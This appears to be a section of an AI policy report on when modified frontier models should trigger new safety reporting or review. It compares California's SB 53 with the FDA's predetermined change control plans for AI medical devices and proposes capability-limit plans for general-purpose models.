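SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but the larger developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report.

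California has in effect asked each large company to write its own retest trigger. The definition can then keep up with new training methods, and outsiders can at least compare the company's decision with its published criteria. But a company can choose vague criteria, and developers have been removing numbers from their policies, as described in the section on retest triggers.

In April 2025, before SB 53, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although it had published one with many earlier models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish a system card, and there was no agreed definition to settle whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model. Under SB 53, critics could check a similar claim against the training total and the company's own account of what counts as a substantial change.

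It can also be unclear whether a company has released a model at all. Schnurr notes that developers often put unreleased versions on public comparison sites, or send a random selection of customers' requests to a new version to test it. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It has a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems, but apparently none for general-purpose models. Counting every trial as a release would place a heavy burden on developers, while counting none would allow a company to let many people use a much more capable version before any duty applied.

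### Medical devices with approved plans for change

Medical device manufacturers have a similar problem when they want to retrain AI software after approval. In the United States, they can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan with the device. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

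A plan covers significant changes that would normally require a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the plan's three parts. The table applies them to an example from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, with some details added for illustration. The device is software that monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

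| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | Patient-monitor example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it must achieve | Retrain the software to give fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many emergencies |
| Modification protocol | The methods for developing, testing and introducing each change | Collect new patient data, test on separate patients and apply fixed pass marks |
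| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol reduces the risks | Explain how the tests would reveal missed emergencies |

If the manufacturer retrains the software as planned, and the new version gives fewer false alarms while still detecting as many emergencies, the manufacturer records the change and releases the update without another FDA review.

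The manufacturer then finds that an improved version can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan covered better detection but not prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new review. Doctors might respond to a prediction differently than to an alarm, for example by giving a drug to a patient who still seems well, and nobody has tested whether that is safe.

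A planned type of change can also fail to meet the plan's requirements. If the protocol requires the software to detect 95 percent of emergencies and a retrained version detects only 93 percent, the manufacturer can't release that version under the plan, even if false alarms have fallen by half. The manufacturer would have to check the FDA's ordinary rules on modifications, which would usually require a new application.

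The FDA also keeps the baseline fixed. A change plan is valid only for the version of the device that the agency approved it with. Some manufacturers get a device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare their device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

A plan for changing one device can still miss the effects on other devices. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital in which one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to monitor them afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. If the retrained system lowers an 80-year-old's estimated risk from 20 percent to 12, and the second system assigns close monitoring only to patients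 above 15 percent, the patient will get less attention after surgery, although nobody has changed the second system or tested it with the new scores. A similar problem arose on the 737 MAX when new software began to rely on unchanged sensors.

### Whether change plans could work for general-purpose models

Change plans work well for the patient monitor because the device has one intended use. Reviewers know what it should do, the manufacturer can measure whether it does so, and any new use falls outside the plan. Retraining the monitor on heart signals also won't give it unrelated capabilities, such as writing malware.

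Schnurr explains that general-purpose models usually lack an initial assessment that defines an intended purpose, so a later change of purpose is hard to identify. If a company's human resources staff use a general assistant to summarise job applications, it isn't clear whether the company has turned the assistant into a high-risk recruitment system. The problem gets harder when a developer adds tools and planning abilities, because the model might then perform part of a high-risk task without anyone deciding to use it for that task.

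The best way to adapt the method is probably to define the plan by the abilities the model must not gain. A developer could get approval for weekly reinforcement learning on programming tasks, as long as the model stayed below fixed limits on tests of dangerous abilities. The protocol would require evaluators to remove the model's refusals, give it the best available harness and compare the results with a fixed baseline. The model would need a full review if a version exceeded a limit or the developer wanted to use a kind of training that the plan didn't cover.

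Suppose the plan allows a success rate of up to 10 percent on a simulated network attack, and the developer has to prove that the updated model stays within that limit. If the model fails all 50 attempts, evaluators can be about 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below 6 percent, so the update passes. At the $100 per attempt assumed in the section on GPT-4o, the test would cost $5,000 a week.

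This would be much better than the one-third rule because it would measure the abilities that worry regulators. It would also be more predictable than asking whether a change was "material". A developer would know before training which updates it could release without seeking approval, and the public would know what the developer had promised to test.

But the plan would protect only against dangers that someone had thought to list. The FDA can send every new use of the patient monitor back for review. A regulator that did the same for a general-purpose model would have to review almost every update, because customers buy such models partly for uses that nobody planned. If it reviewed only increases in listed abilities, a dangerous ability missing from the list could grow untested. Plans that expired after six months would give evaluators a chance to add new dangers and better harnesses,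 but a developer that trained its model every week could release about 26 versions before a plan expired.
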